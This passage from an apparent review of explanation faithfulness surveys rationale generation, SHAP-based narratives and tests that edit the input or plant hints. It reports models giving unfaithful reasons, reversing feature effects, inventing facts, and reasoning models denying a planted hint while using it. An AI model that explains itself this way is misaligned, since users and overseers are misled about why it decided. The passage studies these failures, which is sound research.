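Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) at the Georgia Institute of Technology deliberately gave up faithfulness. They wanted the reason a human player would give, and wrote that it need not reflect the program's real decision process. They expected such sentences to be quick to produce and easy for non-experts to follow. Their paper, *Rationalization*, treated explanation as translation from the states of a game into English. Twelve people thought aloud while playing *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. From their 225 moves with reasons, the researchers wrote a grammar that could generate many more. The network's sentence matched the right grammar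 rule in 69 to 80% of tests, depending on the map, whereas always using the most common rule succeeded at most 20% of the time. But the grammar chose its sentences from the positions and the move, so the test shows that the reason suited the situation, not that it reflected how the program chose its move. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) calls this phase a proof that the approach was feasible, and adds that people found the rationales satisfactory.

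In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a network on reasons that people gave while playing a game. The game paused for ten seconds after each move so that players could explain it. One version of the network saw only a window of 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which is enough for a simple learning program to play well. Another saw the whole board and wrote longer reasons that described more planning. Participants preferred the detailed reasons for helping them form a stable idea of how the program behaves. But if the program playing the game sees only the window, it cannot have moved because of a log on the far side of the board, even if that would be a sensible reason.

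### Deciding and explaining at once

IBM's TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions) trains a system to give reasons without a text generator. In *TED*, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018) compare the method to a supervisor training a new loan officer by showing her applications, the right decision on each and the reason for it, such as "insufficient salary". In the simplest version, each combination of a decision and a reason is one category, such as "refuse, insufficient salary" or "refuse, too much existing debt". An ordinary classifier learns to choose a category, and a final step splits it into a decision and a reason. A later version, described in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019), predicts the two as separate outputs of one model.

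This has practical advantages. The lender chooses the wording of the reasons, and a regulator can ask for the complete list. The system also can't approve a loan for "insufficient salary" unless that combination appeared in the training data.

Hind and colleagues had no set of loan decisions with reasons attached, so they made one from about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. They took two rules that predicted repayment with 72% accuracy, changed every outcome that disagreed with them, and used the rules' conditions as reasons. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then got 99.6% of the decisions and 99.4% of the reasons right. The researchers admit that these figures may be artificially high. In a second test, on noughts and crosses, teaching the reasons along with the moves raised the accuracy of the moves from 96.5% to 97.4%.

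The 99.4% accuracy measures how often the system gave the reason in the data, but the trees may not have used the quantity that the reason names. If most low-paid applicants lived in a few districts, a classifier could learn to output "refuse, insufficient salary" from the postcode. People may also be unable to supply reasons for some decisions. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) points out that it is hard to explain from a loan application why the borrower later defaulted. An officer can say why she refused a loan, but a borrower may default because of an illness that nobody foresaw.

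### Explaining first

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) compared a system that decides first with one that explains first. Both judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". One crowd worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. Crowd workers, who knew the right labels, wrote explanations like this for 570,000 sentence pairs.

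In the system that decides first, one network reads both sentences, chooses a label and passes it to a text generator. Training minimises

α × error on the label + (1 − α) × error on the explanation

with α = 0.6. The system chose the right label 84% of the time, as often as the same network without explanations. But when the researchers read its explanations for the first 100 test cases, only about 35% of those that came with a correct label were correct themselves. In the other design, a generator first writes an explanation, and a separate network picks the label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to about 82%, while correct explanations rose to 64%. The order is not the whole cause, because the better version also used attention. Without it, the figure was 50%. The researchers had also tuned the first system for its labels and the second for its explanations.

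The researchers had to read the explanations because automatic scores did not separate correct explanations from wrong ones. The first system's explanations scored 22.4 against a person's on a standard measure of word overlap, almost the same as one person's scored against another's (22.5), though most of the system's were wrong. Researchers who use this collection still compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand, according to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023).

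| Order | What the decision can depend on | What the reason can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, then explain | The whole input | The input and the decision |
| Both at once | The whole input | The whole input |
| Explain, then decide | Only the reason | The whole input |

Explaining first is the only order in which rewriting the reason can change the decision. To see how much this guarantees, it helps to look at a simpler system in which the reason consists of words copied from the input. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola built one at MIT in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). It predicts how a beer reviewer rated a beer's appearance, smell and palate. One network, the selector, reads the whole review and picks out some words, and a second network predicts the rating from those words alone. As MIT News' *Making computers explain themselves* describes the training, the system gets credit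 for accurate predictions and for choosing short passages of consecutive words. In effect it minimises

error on the rating + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × breaks between them

The system was not given human rationales to copy, but its selections agreed well with sentences that people had marked. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) reports that when the system selected between 7 and 14% of the review, 96% of the selected words fell inside the marked sentences for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A system that ranked words by attention reached 81%, 88% and 65%. This agreement is better evidence than it would be if the system had trained on the marked sentences, but it still measures only agreement with people.

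Lei's system guarantees that the second network receives only the selected words of the review. A review article, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), says that a good rationale should be sufficient, meaning that the selected words alone lead to the same prediction. Lei's system meets this condition by construction. The article also says that a rationale should be comprehensive, meaning that the remaining words should not be enough to predict the label. Lei's system does not guarantee this, because if a reviewer praises the smell twice, it can save words by selecting only one of the two passages.

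The guarantee also doesn't cover the selector. As with leakage in a concept bottleneck, the selector could encode the rating for the second network, for example by selecting "a" for a good smell and "the" for a bad one. The agreement with people's marks suggests this didn't happen with the beer reviews, but the design doesn't rule it out. Even when the selected words are sensible, the guarantee doesn't cover how the second network used them.

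A system that writes a full sentence before deciding has more room for such signals. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from a human explanation alone, and it was right 97% of the time. Some of this accuracy probably comes from standard wording. An explanation that contains "does not imply" usually belongs to the label "neither", so the deciding network may be able to choose the label from those three words alone. The generator could reach "neither" for a bad reason and write a sentence about children and daughters in the usual form, which could lead the deciding network to output "neither" as well.

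### What the training rewards

Suppose that every photograph of a cardinal in a collection comes from one photographer, whose watermark is in the corner. One classifier learns to recognise the watermark, and another learns to recognise the red beak. An annotator who sees a photograph and the label "cardinal" writes "it has a red beak". If developers train a narrator for each classifier on this sentence, the following argument applies:

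1. Training compares the narrator's sentence with the annotator's.
2. The annotator's sentence depends on the photograph and the right label. It would be the same whichever classifier the developers used.
3. As long as the two classifiers give the same answers, their narrators have the same target and earn the same reward for reaching it.
4. Training on human rationales therefore doesn't favour a narrator that reports what its classifier relied on.

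For the watermark classifier, training even penalizes the narrator for giving the true reason. A narrator that gives the annotator's sentence about the beak a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. One that strongly prefers "there is a watermark in the corner" and gives the annotator's sentence a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

The argument does not show that all such narratives are false. "It has a red beak" is true of the second classifier. A narrator may also have the information needed to tell the classifiers apart. The bird narrator did, because its input came from a late layer of the classifier. But training does not reward a narrator for using that information, and the bird watchers' rankings suggest how well it can do with the label alone.

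Checking the sentences against the image can improve them. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) adds a critic, a network that tests whether each phrase of an explanation matches something in the picture. This should catch a narrator that mentions a red eye where there is none. However, the cardinal does have a red beak, so the sentence about it passes for both classifiers.

Attention alignment is more promising because it depends on the classifier. If the watermark classifier attends to the corner, an aligned narrator gets little information about the beak. But it may still mention the beak if it receives the answer "cardinal" and has learned that people usually explain this answer by the beak. Kim and colleagues also warn that a region with high attention may not affect the controller's behaviour, though a further step can remove such regions. Identifying the right region still doesn't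 establish the reason, since a controller that attends to a traffic light may respond to its colour or may just slow down wherever there are traffic lights.

Camburu and colleagues offer a different reassurance by showing that shortcuts produce poor explanations. Certain words in their data predict the label. "Sleeping", for instance, occurs mostly in contradictions. A network given only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right, but when they trained such a network to write explanations, only about 7 in 100 were correct. A good explanation is thus evidence that some part of the system used both sentences. That part may not have made the decision, because the label classifier can rely on "sleeping" while the text generator uses both sentences.

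Explaining first does not solve the problem either. A generator could detect the watermark and write "it has a red beak", and the second network could read this and answer "cardinal". The sentence would then cause the answer even though the beak played no part in it. Learning from people's reasons may teach the classifier itself to use the beak if it shares a network with the generator, but somebody would have to test this, for example by removing the watermark.

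Most of these researchers did not claim that their explanations were faithful to the model. Hendricks and colleagues distinguished justifying a classification from reporting how the classifier reached it, and chose the former because it may be more useful to non-experts. Hind and colleagues wrote that TED replicates a human expert's reasoning and does not probe the model's. Showing a user "it has a red beak" as the classifier's reason can therefore mislead them.

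### Contradictory reasons

A narrator that learns what people usually write may also contradict itself. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, give the example of a system that explains one answer by saying there is a dog in an image and another by saying there is no dog in the same image. They searched for inputs that would make a system write a complete sentence contradicting its earlier one, and found a significant number of contradictions in a system for judging sentence pairs like those above.

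Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), points out that two contradictory explanations can both be faithful. Suppose a system answers two questions about one photograph, and its first explanation mentions a dog while its second says there is no dog. If the system detected a dog while answering the first question but not the second, both explanations are accurate and the fault is in its decisions. If it detected the dog both times, the second explanation is false. Either case would worry the person in charge of the system, but the explanations alone do not show which one occurred.

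Consistency is even weaker evidence that an explanation reflects how the classifier made its decision. A narrator that writes "it has a red beak" about every cardinal will never contradict itself, but its classifier may still rely on the watermark.

### Language models that explain on request

Developers no longer have to collect reasons for each task, because a large language model's training data already includes many human explanations. Further training usually rewards answers that people like. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) discusses three forms of explanation for such models: highlighted words, free-text reasons and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out steps before its answer. A model decides before it explains when someone asks whether a claim is true and then why, but it explains first when asked to reason step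 by step.

The second request guarantees less than the design that Camburu and colleagues tested. Their deciding network received only the explanation, whereas a language model normally still has the question in its input when it writes the answer. The model may therefore use the steps or answer directly from the question.

The decision model and the narrator are now the same network, which is an improvement because what the model computed while answering can be available when it explains the answer. But if the model rejects a claim because of the newspaper's name and then writes that the dates do not match, the explanation will look convincing to anyone who prefers reasons about dates.

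To close the gap, developers have to make the training target depend on the model itself. Some recent methods reward narratives that pass a faithfulness test, and others train a model on measured causes of its own decisions. Sun's thesis includes two methods that find which parts of the input mattered to the model's prediction, then use those parts to guide the sentences it writes.

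## Turning feature scores into a story, and checking the story against the scores

Measuring what affected a decision is easiest when the inputs already have names, as in a table of loan applications. Developers can use a method called SHAP to split the decision model's score among the features, then have a language model turn the resulting table into a narrative. The language model only has to report a short list of numbers correctly, without working out why the lender refused someone, and anyone who has the list can check the narrative against it.

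### Dividing the score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a baseline case, such as an average applicant, and changes the features one at a time to those of the real applicant. Each change moves the score. Since the size of the move can depend on which features have already changed, SHAP considers every possible order and averages the moves for each feature. In symbols, feature i gets

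φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have baseline values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The contributions sum to the applicant's score minus the baseline score.

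In the loan formula, the order makes no difference, so with a baseline of 0 for everything, the refused applicant's SHAP scores are her points, which are +2 for income, −6 for missed payments and +1 for her year at the address. Now suppose the lender adds a two-point bonus for anyone with an income of at least 1 and at least one year at their address, which raises her score to −1. Income triggers the bonus in the half of the orders where it comes after the address, and the address triggers it in the other half, so SHAP gives income +3 and the address +2. But if she had no income, she would lose four points rather than three, because a SHAP score is a share of the total, which can differ from the effect of removing the feature.

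The baseline acts as the foil, so changing it can change the story. A narrator using the original formula and the all-zero baseline would write "your income helped, but your missed payments outweighed it". If the baseline were instead the approved applicant whose income was 3, it would write "your income was the main reason". Both would accurately report the SHAP table. But the developer chooses the baseline, and the applicant may never hear what it was. In practice it is often an average over a whole data set, whereas an applicant may want to know how she differs from people who got the loan.

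### Writing the story

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2025) introduced XAIstories, in which a language model writes a narrative from the output of an explanation method. One version uses SHAP scores for tabular data, and another counterfactual changes to images. Lay readers preferred the stories to the raw scores, but this is evidence only that the stories are plausible. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) extended the method in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. Their prompt describes the data and what SHAP scores mean, then lists the applicant's details beside the averages for successful applicants. It also gives the predicted risk, the cut-off for refusal, and the three features with the largest SHAP scores. In one resulting narrative, an applicant reads that the 48 months requested for repayment is dramatically longer than the average of around 18 among approved applicants.

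The SHAP table shows a number for the length of the loan, but not why a long loan would be risky. If the narrator adds a reason, it comes from the language model's general knowledge, and the table can't confirm that the decision model worked that way.

Explingo, by Zytek and colleagues (2024), pairs a narrator with a grader, a second language model that scores the narratives. *NEURON*, by Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), uses a strict measure of completeness in the same style, counting a feature only if the narrative gives its name, value and correct direction. A narrative of the refused loan that mentions all three features but omits the number of missed payments would score two thirds.

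NEURON predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. To reduce mistakes, ordinary code writes the passages that list each feature, its value and the direction of its effect, and a language model writes the interpretation. The language model still added information that its inputs did not support. The decision model also receives 32 numbers that encode a patient's place in a catalogue of medical terms. The developers merged these numbers into a single item because none has a meaning of its own. The narratives covered 94% of the SHAP total on average, but that total leaves out the 32 numbers and any feature with a very small score. A narrative could therefore cover 100% of the total without mentioning something that strongly affected the prediction.

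### Checking the story

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) developed a way to check such narratives. A language model extracts each feature's stated rank in importance, sign (whether it counted for or against the applicant) and value from the finished text. A simple program then compares these with the SHAP table.

Suppose the refused applicant reads: "Your low income was the main reason, followed by your two missed payments. Your one year at this address helped a little." With the all-zero baseline, the audit gives the results below.

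| Feature | SHAP table | Narrative | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1st, against, 2 | 2nd, against, 2 | Rank |
| Income | 2nd, for, 1 | 1st, against, no value | Rank and sign |
| Years at the address | 3rd, for, 1 | 3rd, for, 1 | None |

Rank accuracy is 1 in 3 and sign accuracy is 2 in 3. Value accuracy is perfect, because Van den Bulck and colleagues don't score values that the narrative leaves out. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts them as correct. Under either rule, a narrator that writes "several missed payments" cannot get the number wrong, so it can improve its score by being vague.

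He and Martens use the audit to correct the narratives as well as grade them. In the simplest of their five designs, one language model extracts the claims, a program lists the errors, and the narrator revises its text. They tested the system on 100 cases from five data sets, including credit decisions, exam results and strokes, with four features in each narrative. They started from the worst of four batches from an older DeepSeek model to leave room for improvement. About 30 of its 100 narratives contained an error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, this fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. Some other models did better when another component added instructions for fixing the errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 still had 14 faulty narratives with only a list of errors, but 5 with the added instructions.

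Two designs included an agent that suggested ways to make the text flow better. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of these designs ended with 28 faulty narratives, and rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86%. The agent might suggest putting all the favourable factors together, which reads better but breaks the order of importance, or reversing a feature's influence to agree with common sense. A developer who asked only for better prose would have made the explanations more plausible but less faithful to the scores.

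Most of the errors still recorded after nine revisions came from the auditor misreading the narratives. If a narrative calls one factor "slight" and the next "minor", even a careful reader may not know which matters more. He and Martens tried a majority vote among five language models, which left one faulty narrative in the best design. But the vote misread the text in 18 cases, and in 4 of those none of the five models had read it correctly. Longer narratives were harder to read accurately. When each covered eight features, the measured rank accuracy of the same starting texts ranged from 66% to 78%, depending on which model read them.

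These mistakes made narratives look worse than they were. Overlooking a real error would be more serious, but He and Martens did not check whether the auditor did this, because earlier work had found no such cases. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct, so the audit is accurate enough to compare narrators but not to certify every narrative.

### When ordinary meanings override the scores

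Van den Bulck and colleagues used the audit to test whether some groups of people get worse explanations than others. They took 400 people who received an unfavourable prediction, 100 from each of four data sets on loans, employees, school pupils and law students. Five language models wrote the narratives, each covering three features. None of the decision models used protected attributes such as sex, age, race and health.

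| Narrator | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The models copied the values easily, but the smaller ones often got the direction of a feature's effect wrong. In 86% of all sign errors, the narrator presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. The two smallest models did this with more than half of the favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. He and Martens report a similar case, in which the narrator described a lack of family support as a disadvantage although it had raised a pupil's predicted chance of passing.

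In the loan data, many of the errors came from three values that sound bad but had favourable SHAP scores: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these correctly. The SHAP score in the prompt showed that the "critical" history had counted in the applicant's favour, but the model followed the word's ordinary association instead and wrote what people would normally write about a critical credit history.

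The labels in this data set may also be wrong. *South German Credit Data* (Grömping, 2019) reports that the widely used version has the wrong descriptions for several codes. According to her corrections, people listed as having no checking account actually had a good balance, and those with a "critical" history had repaid their loans on time. If so, the decision model was right to treat these values as favourable, GPT-4o mini's general knowledge about critical credit histories was sound, and the mistake was in the semantic association between a code and a phrase. The audit can't detect this kind of mistake because it treats the labels in the table as correct, so it would give full marks to a narrator that told a reliable borrower, "your critical credit history helped you".

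A second kind of error arose when the prompt contained no obvious reason for the unfavourable decision. For a third of the school pupils, all three listed features had pushed the prediction towards passing. Two of the language models described some of these features as risks, telling pupils who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". The prompt included both the pupil's predicted risk of failing and the researchers' 10% cut-off. The narrator could therefore have truthfully written that the main factors were in the pupil's favour but the predicted risk was still above 10%.

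GPT-4o mini went further with the employees and changed the facts. For people who had received job offers from elsewhere, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and then explained why this might count against them. Limited external offers was the most common answer among employees with a favourable prediction.

Such errors can affect groups unequally even if the narrator ignores which group a person belongs to. In the employee data, one to five years of experience always counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Because 53% of the women and 26% of the men had that much experience, GPT-4o mini gave the most important feature the right sign for only 37% of women, against 70% of men. Young employees were also more likely to have this much experience. When the researchers changed only their stated age, accuracy barely moved, from 34% to 32%,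 so the problem lay in their experience rather than the label "young".

For other differences, the label itself was the cause. When the researchers changed the health label of pupils in good health to "bad", the share of GPT-4o mini's narratives that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%. Nearly half of its mentions of poor health presented it as affecting the outcome, although the prompt specified that the decision model had not used health. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included a disclaimer that race or gender had played no part in the decision in its narratives for 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white applicants. The disclaimer was true, but narratives were limited to 250 words, and those that included it covered fewer of the applicant's other features.

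The stronger models did better, and none of the differences in faithfulness between groups appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. Errors in reporting SHAP scores may therefore become rare as models improve. But a lender that doesn't want to send applicants' records to another company may run a small model on its own computers, so the results for weaker models still matter.

### A model that has learned nothing

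If a narrator relies on general knowledge instead of the scores, its text should stay much the same when the scores become meaningless. Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISSOLVR* with a system that predicts how well a chemical dissolves. A language model receives the SHAP scores, the paths taken through the decision trees and a table of interactions between the two substances, and writes an explanation for chemists. They produced explanations for 30 samples from the trained decision model, then repeated this with a randomly initialised copy that had learned nothing, using the same prompt template. Another language model rated how closely the two explanations in each pair agreed, from 1 to 5.

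Agreement averaged 1.83. It was lowest on the conclusion, at 1.37, and highest on which points the explanations covered, at 2.53. The narrator's account of the chemistry evidently depended on the numbers. This is a better result than that for automatic labels of sparse autoencoders, which scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones.

Ramani and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the explanations are strictly faithful to the evidence, because a narrator that reversed every sign would also write very different texts for the two models. To interpret the 1.83, we would also want to know how closely two explanations of the same trained model agree, since a language model's account may vary between attempts. The test is useful for catching a narrator that ignores its input, but the audit of ranks, signs and values is still needed to check whether the narrator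 reports that input correctly.

### From the decision model to the scores

A narrative built this way depends on two links, one from the decision model to the SHAP scores and another from the scores to the text, and the audit covers only the second. As He and Martens acknowledge, measuring faithfulness this way assumes that the scores are fully faithful to the decision model. Suppose a programming error swaps two columns of the loan table, so that income gets −6 and missed payments +2. The narrator writes "your income was the main reason for the refusal", and the audit finds no error in rank or sign.

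Chandrasekaran and colleagues are unusual in measuring the two links separately. For the first, they checked that the SHAP scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline, and found a practically perfect match. This can reveal a faulty calculation, but it would not catch the swapped columns, because −6, +2 and +1 have the same total as before. They also applied a more demanding measure, called infidelity:

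infidelity = average of [ (sum of the SHAP scores of the masked features) − (actual change in the output) ]²

The program masks random features, adds up their SHAP scores, and compares the sum with the change in the prediction. In the loan with the bonus, masking income changes the prediction by 4 points, but income's SHAP score is 3, so the squared error is 1. This measure depends on how the decision model behaves, so the swapped columns would do badly on it.

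Correlated features can also lead a narrator to name the wrong main factor. The solubility model uses both the temperature and one divided by the temperature, which carry the same information. In one prediction, SHAP gave +0.151 to the first and +0.143 to the second. The largest single score was −0.185, for the complexity of the molecule, so a narrator that ranked features by their individual scores would name complexity as the main factor. But the two temperature scores together come to +0.293. Ramani and colleagues also add up the scores in groups, which solves the problem here because the two features obviously belong together. The grouping is less obvious in a loan file with several overlapping measures of debt, and a narrative limited to the top three features could leave out debt.

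SHAP also needs substitute values for the features it has not yet changed. Suppose a formula scores people by 2 × income. Half the applicants live in a poor district and have an income of 1, and the other half live in a rich district and have an income of 3. The average score is 4, and an applicant from the poor district scores 2. One version of SHAP fills in each missing feature without regard to the others, and it correctly gives income −2 and the district 0. But to calculate these values, it scores people with an income of 1 in the rich district, and no such people exist. This does no harm with this formula, but a neural network or a forest of decision trees has had no training on such combinations. Its outputs for them may be arbitrary, and they still affect the SHAP scores of real applicants.

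Another version avoids impossible combinations by filling in the values that usually go with the known ones. Knowing either that the applicant lives in the poor district or what her income is then lowers her expected score from 4 to 2. SHAP divides the two points equally, so income and district each get −1. A narrator could write "partly because of your district" and pass the audit, although the formula doesn't contain the district. Running the formula again with the rich district and the same income would expose the error, because her score would stay at 2.

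## Tests that change the input and watch the narrative

Changing the input can also expose a false reason when a language model explains its own answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-72B a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model gave a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the description doesn't settle the matter, and explained that he might be sweeping inside. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model gave 93.8% to the answer that he is outdoors, and explained that sweeping the ground implies this. But the original description also said he was sweeping the ground, and the model had treated that as inconclusive.

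If one edit reverses the decision and nothing else differs, the decision depended on what the researchers edited, so a faithful narrative of the new decision should mention it. The edit also supplies the foil, since "greyish" is the only difference between the case where the model answered "outdoors" and the case where it didn't. Researchers usually switch off random sampling so that the answer can't change by chance. They don't need to see inside the network, so outsiders can test commercial models too. A failure is good evidence against a narrative, but a pass is weaker evidence for it because the narrative may be wrong about everything the researchers didn't edit.

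### Inserted words

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced this form of the test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They trained a small language model, T5-base, to give answers and reasons on three tasks: the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, multiple-choice questions about common sense, and ComVE, where the model must pick the sentence that violates common sense. They trained another copy of T5-base to propose short insertions that would change the answer, and tried four at each of four places in the text. They also inserted random adjectives and adverbs.

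In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. When the second sentence became "A tall person in a blue suit", the model sensibly answered "contradiction" but gave the reason "A man is not a tall person".

Atanasova and colleagues tried four model designs. With one of them, an insertion changed the answer for 65% of the e-SNLI pairs, and in 53% of those cases the model's reason included none of the inserted words. They had therefore found an unfaithful reason for about 35% of all pairs. Across the designs and tasks, this share ranged from 31% to 59%. These numbers depend on how many insertions are tried, since more attempts will find more that change the answer, and they warn against treating the numbers as an overall rate of unfaithfulness.

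Writing the reason before making the decision didn't help. In one design, one model wrote the reason and a second decided from both the input and the reason. This design had slightly more detected failures than a single model trained to do both jobs on e-SNLI and ComVE, and clearly more on the common-sense questions (59% against 51%). This fits the earlier worry that a model that can still see the input when it decides can ignore the reason.

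The researchers also reversed the test by turning a narrative into a new input. A model had answered that people talking to each other might not be having a chat, because "people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the first implies the second. The stated reason was therefore not enough to produce the original answer. This test found unfaithful reasons for 8 to 10% of e-SNLI cases and 23 to 40% of ComVE cases, although the researchers could build a new input for fewer than half of the e-SNLI cases.

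Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion may also work indirectly, by shifting a model's focus to another part of the text, which then determines the answer. Perhaps "greyish" made Qwen give more weight to the sweeping. Qwen's narrative would then be partly right, but would still leave out the word that caused the change.

### Suggested answers and planted hints

Many users tell a model what they think the answer is. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested how this and other influences affect chain-of-thought reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some of their prompts suggested an answer, others included worked examples whose answer was always A, and others could lead the model to rely on a stereotype. The reasoning failed the test if the answer changed and the steps didn't mention the influence.

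Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate the design with a question that asks for the value of 3!, which is 1 × 2 × 3. Without a suggested answer, the model multiplies and chooses 6. When the prompt suggests 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3. A reader would see an arithmetic mistake but not that the model was following a suggestion. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarises Turpin's finding similarly: suggestions shifted the answers significantly, but the written steps did not mention them.

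When Parcalabescu and Frank ran this test on 11 open models, the results depended heavily on training. On 100 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, the basic versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon passed in 1 to 6% of cases, while versions trained further to follow instructions and chat passed in 18 to 47%. GPT-2, by far the weakest model, passed every time because the added text never changed its answer, so there was no effect for it to leave out of its explanation.

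Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the influence of the changed input, and so shouldn't be expected to report it. This is a good reason not to call the model dishonest, but it doesn't make the narrative faithful. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment hadn't noticed that position affected their choice of stockings, and their explanations were still wrong. An applicant who is given the wrong reason for a refusal is misinformed whether or not the lender's model could have identified the right one.

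In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering. They planted hints in questions and checked whether the model mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, cite this study as part of the evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but can still improve. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes a worse failure than omitting the hint, in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then used the hint.

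*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful. For example, if a hint points to option B, the model might try B first, substitute it into the equation and find that it works. The written steps then accurately explain why the model chose B over A, but not why it chose B over the option it would have chosen without the hint, which is what the test measures. The defence is weaker for "3! = 3", because no correct calculation gives that result.

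### Edits to whole concepts

Changing a single word is also a poor way to test whether a model relies on a concept such as an applicant's sex. A woman's loan application may reveal her sex through her title, first name, pronouns and employment history. Deleting "Mrs" would leave the other clues, so the decision might stay the same even if the model treats women worse. To test for this, researchers have to change all the clues together and keep her finances the same.

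Matton and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Walk the Talk?*. As Parcalabescu and Frank describe it, they compared what a model claims is important with what its reactions to edits show is important. Another language model can judge how much importance a narrative gives to a concept. String matching can't do this, and would miss that "She seems unlikely to work full-time with small children" refers to sex and family, because the sentence uses neither word. The weakness is that both the editing and the judging now depend on language models, and an edit meant to change only the applicant's sex may also change how confident her letter sounds.

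*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences that nobody had thought of in advance. Siegel and colleagues report that it compared pairs of inputs for decisions about hiring, loans and university admission, using eight leading language models. It found effects of gender, race and religion that the models' explanations didn't mention, along with less familiar ones, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing. This is close to the check on many decisions that Norvig wanted, but each pair also tests the explanation of a particular decision.

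### Narrators that mention everything

A narrator can pass a simple mention test by repeating the entire input as its explanation, which omits no decisive word but doesn't show readers which words were decisive. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out this loophole in *The Probabilities Also Matter* and found a milder version in practice. They gave Llama 2 models 20 examples of human explanations for each task, then inserted random adjectives and adverbs into new cases. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, gave these results when it answered before explaining.

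| Task | Decisive insertions it failed to mention | Correlation between effect and mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 29% | 0.41 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24% | 0.08 |
| ComVE (finding the absurd sentence) | 70% | 0.17 |

The explanations for ECQA did best of the three on the simple test. But the human examples for that task are long and repeat much of the question, and the model imitated them, so it mentioned most insertions whether they mattered or not.

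The correlation in the last column repairs this. It is high only if the narrator mentions influential words more often than unimportant ones. To measure influence, the researchers used the total change in the probabilities of the possible answers:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the edit, and TVD stands for total variation distance. In one example, the text describes a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model must judge whether the horses are scrawny. When the researchers added "joyous" before "horses", "neutral" fell from 75.0% to 4.9%, "contradiction" rose from 23.6% to 94.4%, and the third answer stayed at 0.1%. The TVD is half the sum of the 70.1 and 70.8 point changes, or about 0.70. The model explained that "the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny". The inference is odd, but the explanation does mention the added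 word. Using probabilities also avoids an arbitrary cut-off, where a shift from 49% to 51% can reverse a decision but a much larger shift from 1% to 49% can't.

Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. The 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a version that records only whether the decision changed, and found that it agreed closely with the original. It uses the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no quantities. Suppose researchers make 100 edits with these results:

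| | Narrative mentions the edit | Narrative doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit reverses the decision | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Edit doesn't reverse it | 14 | 56 | 70 |
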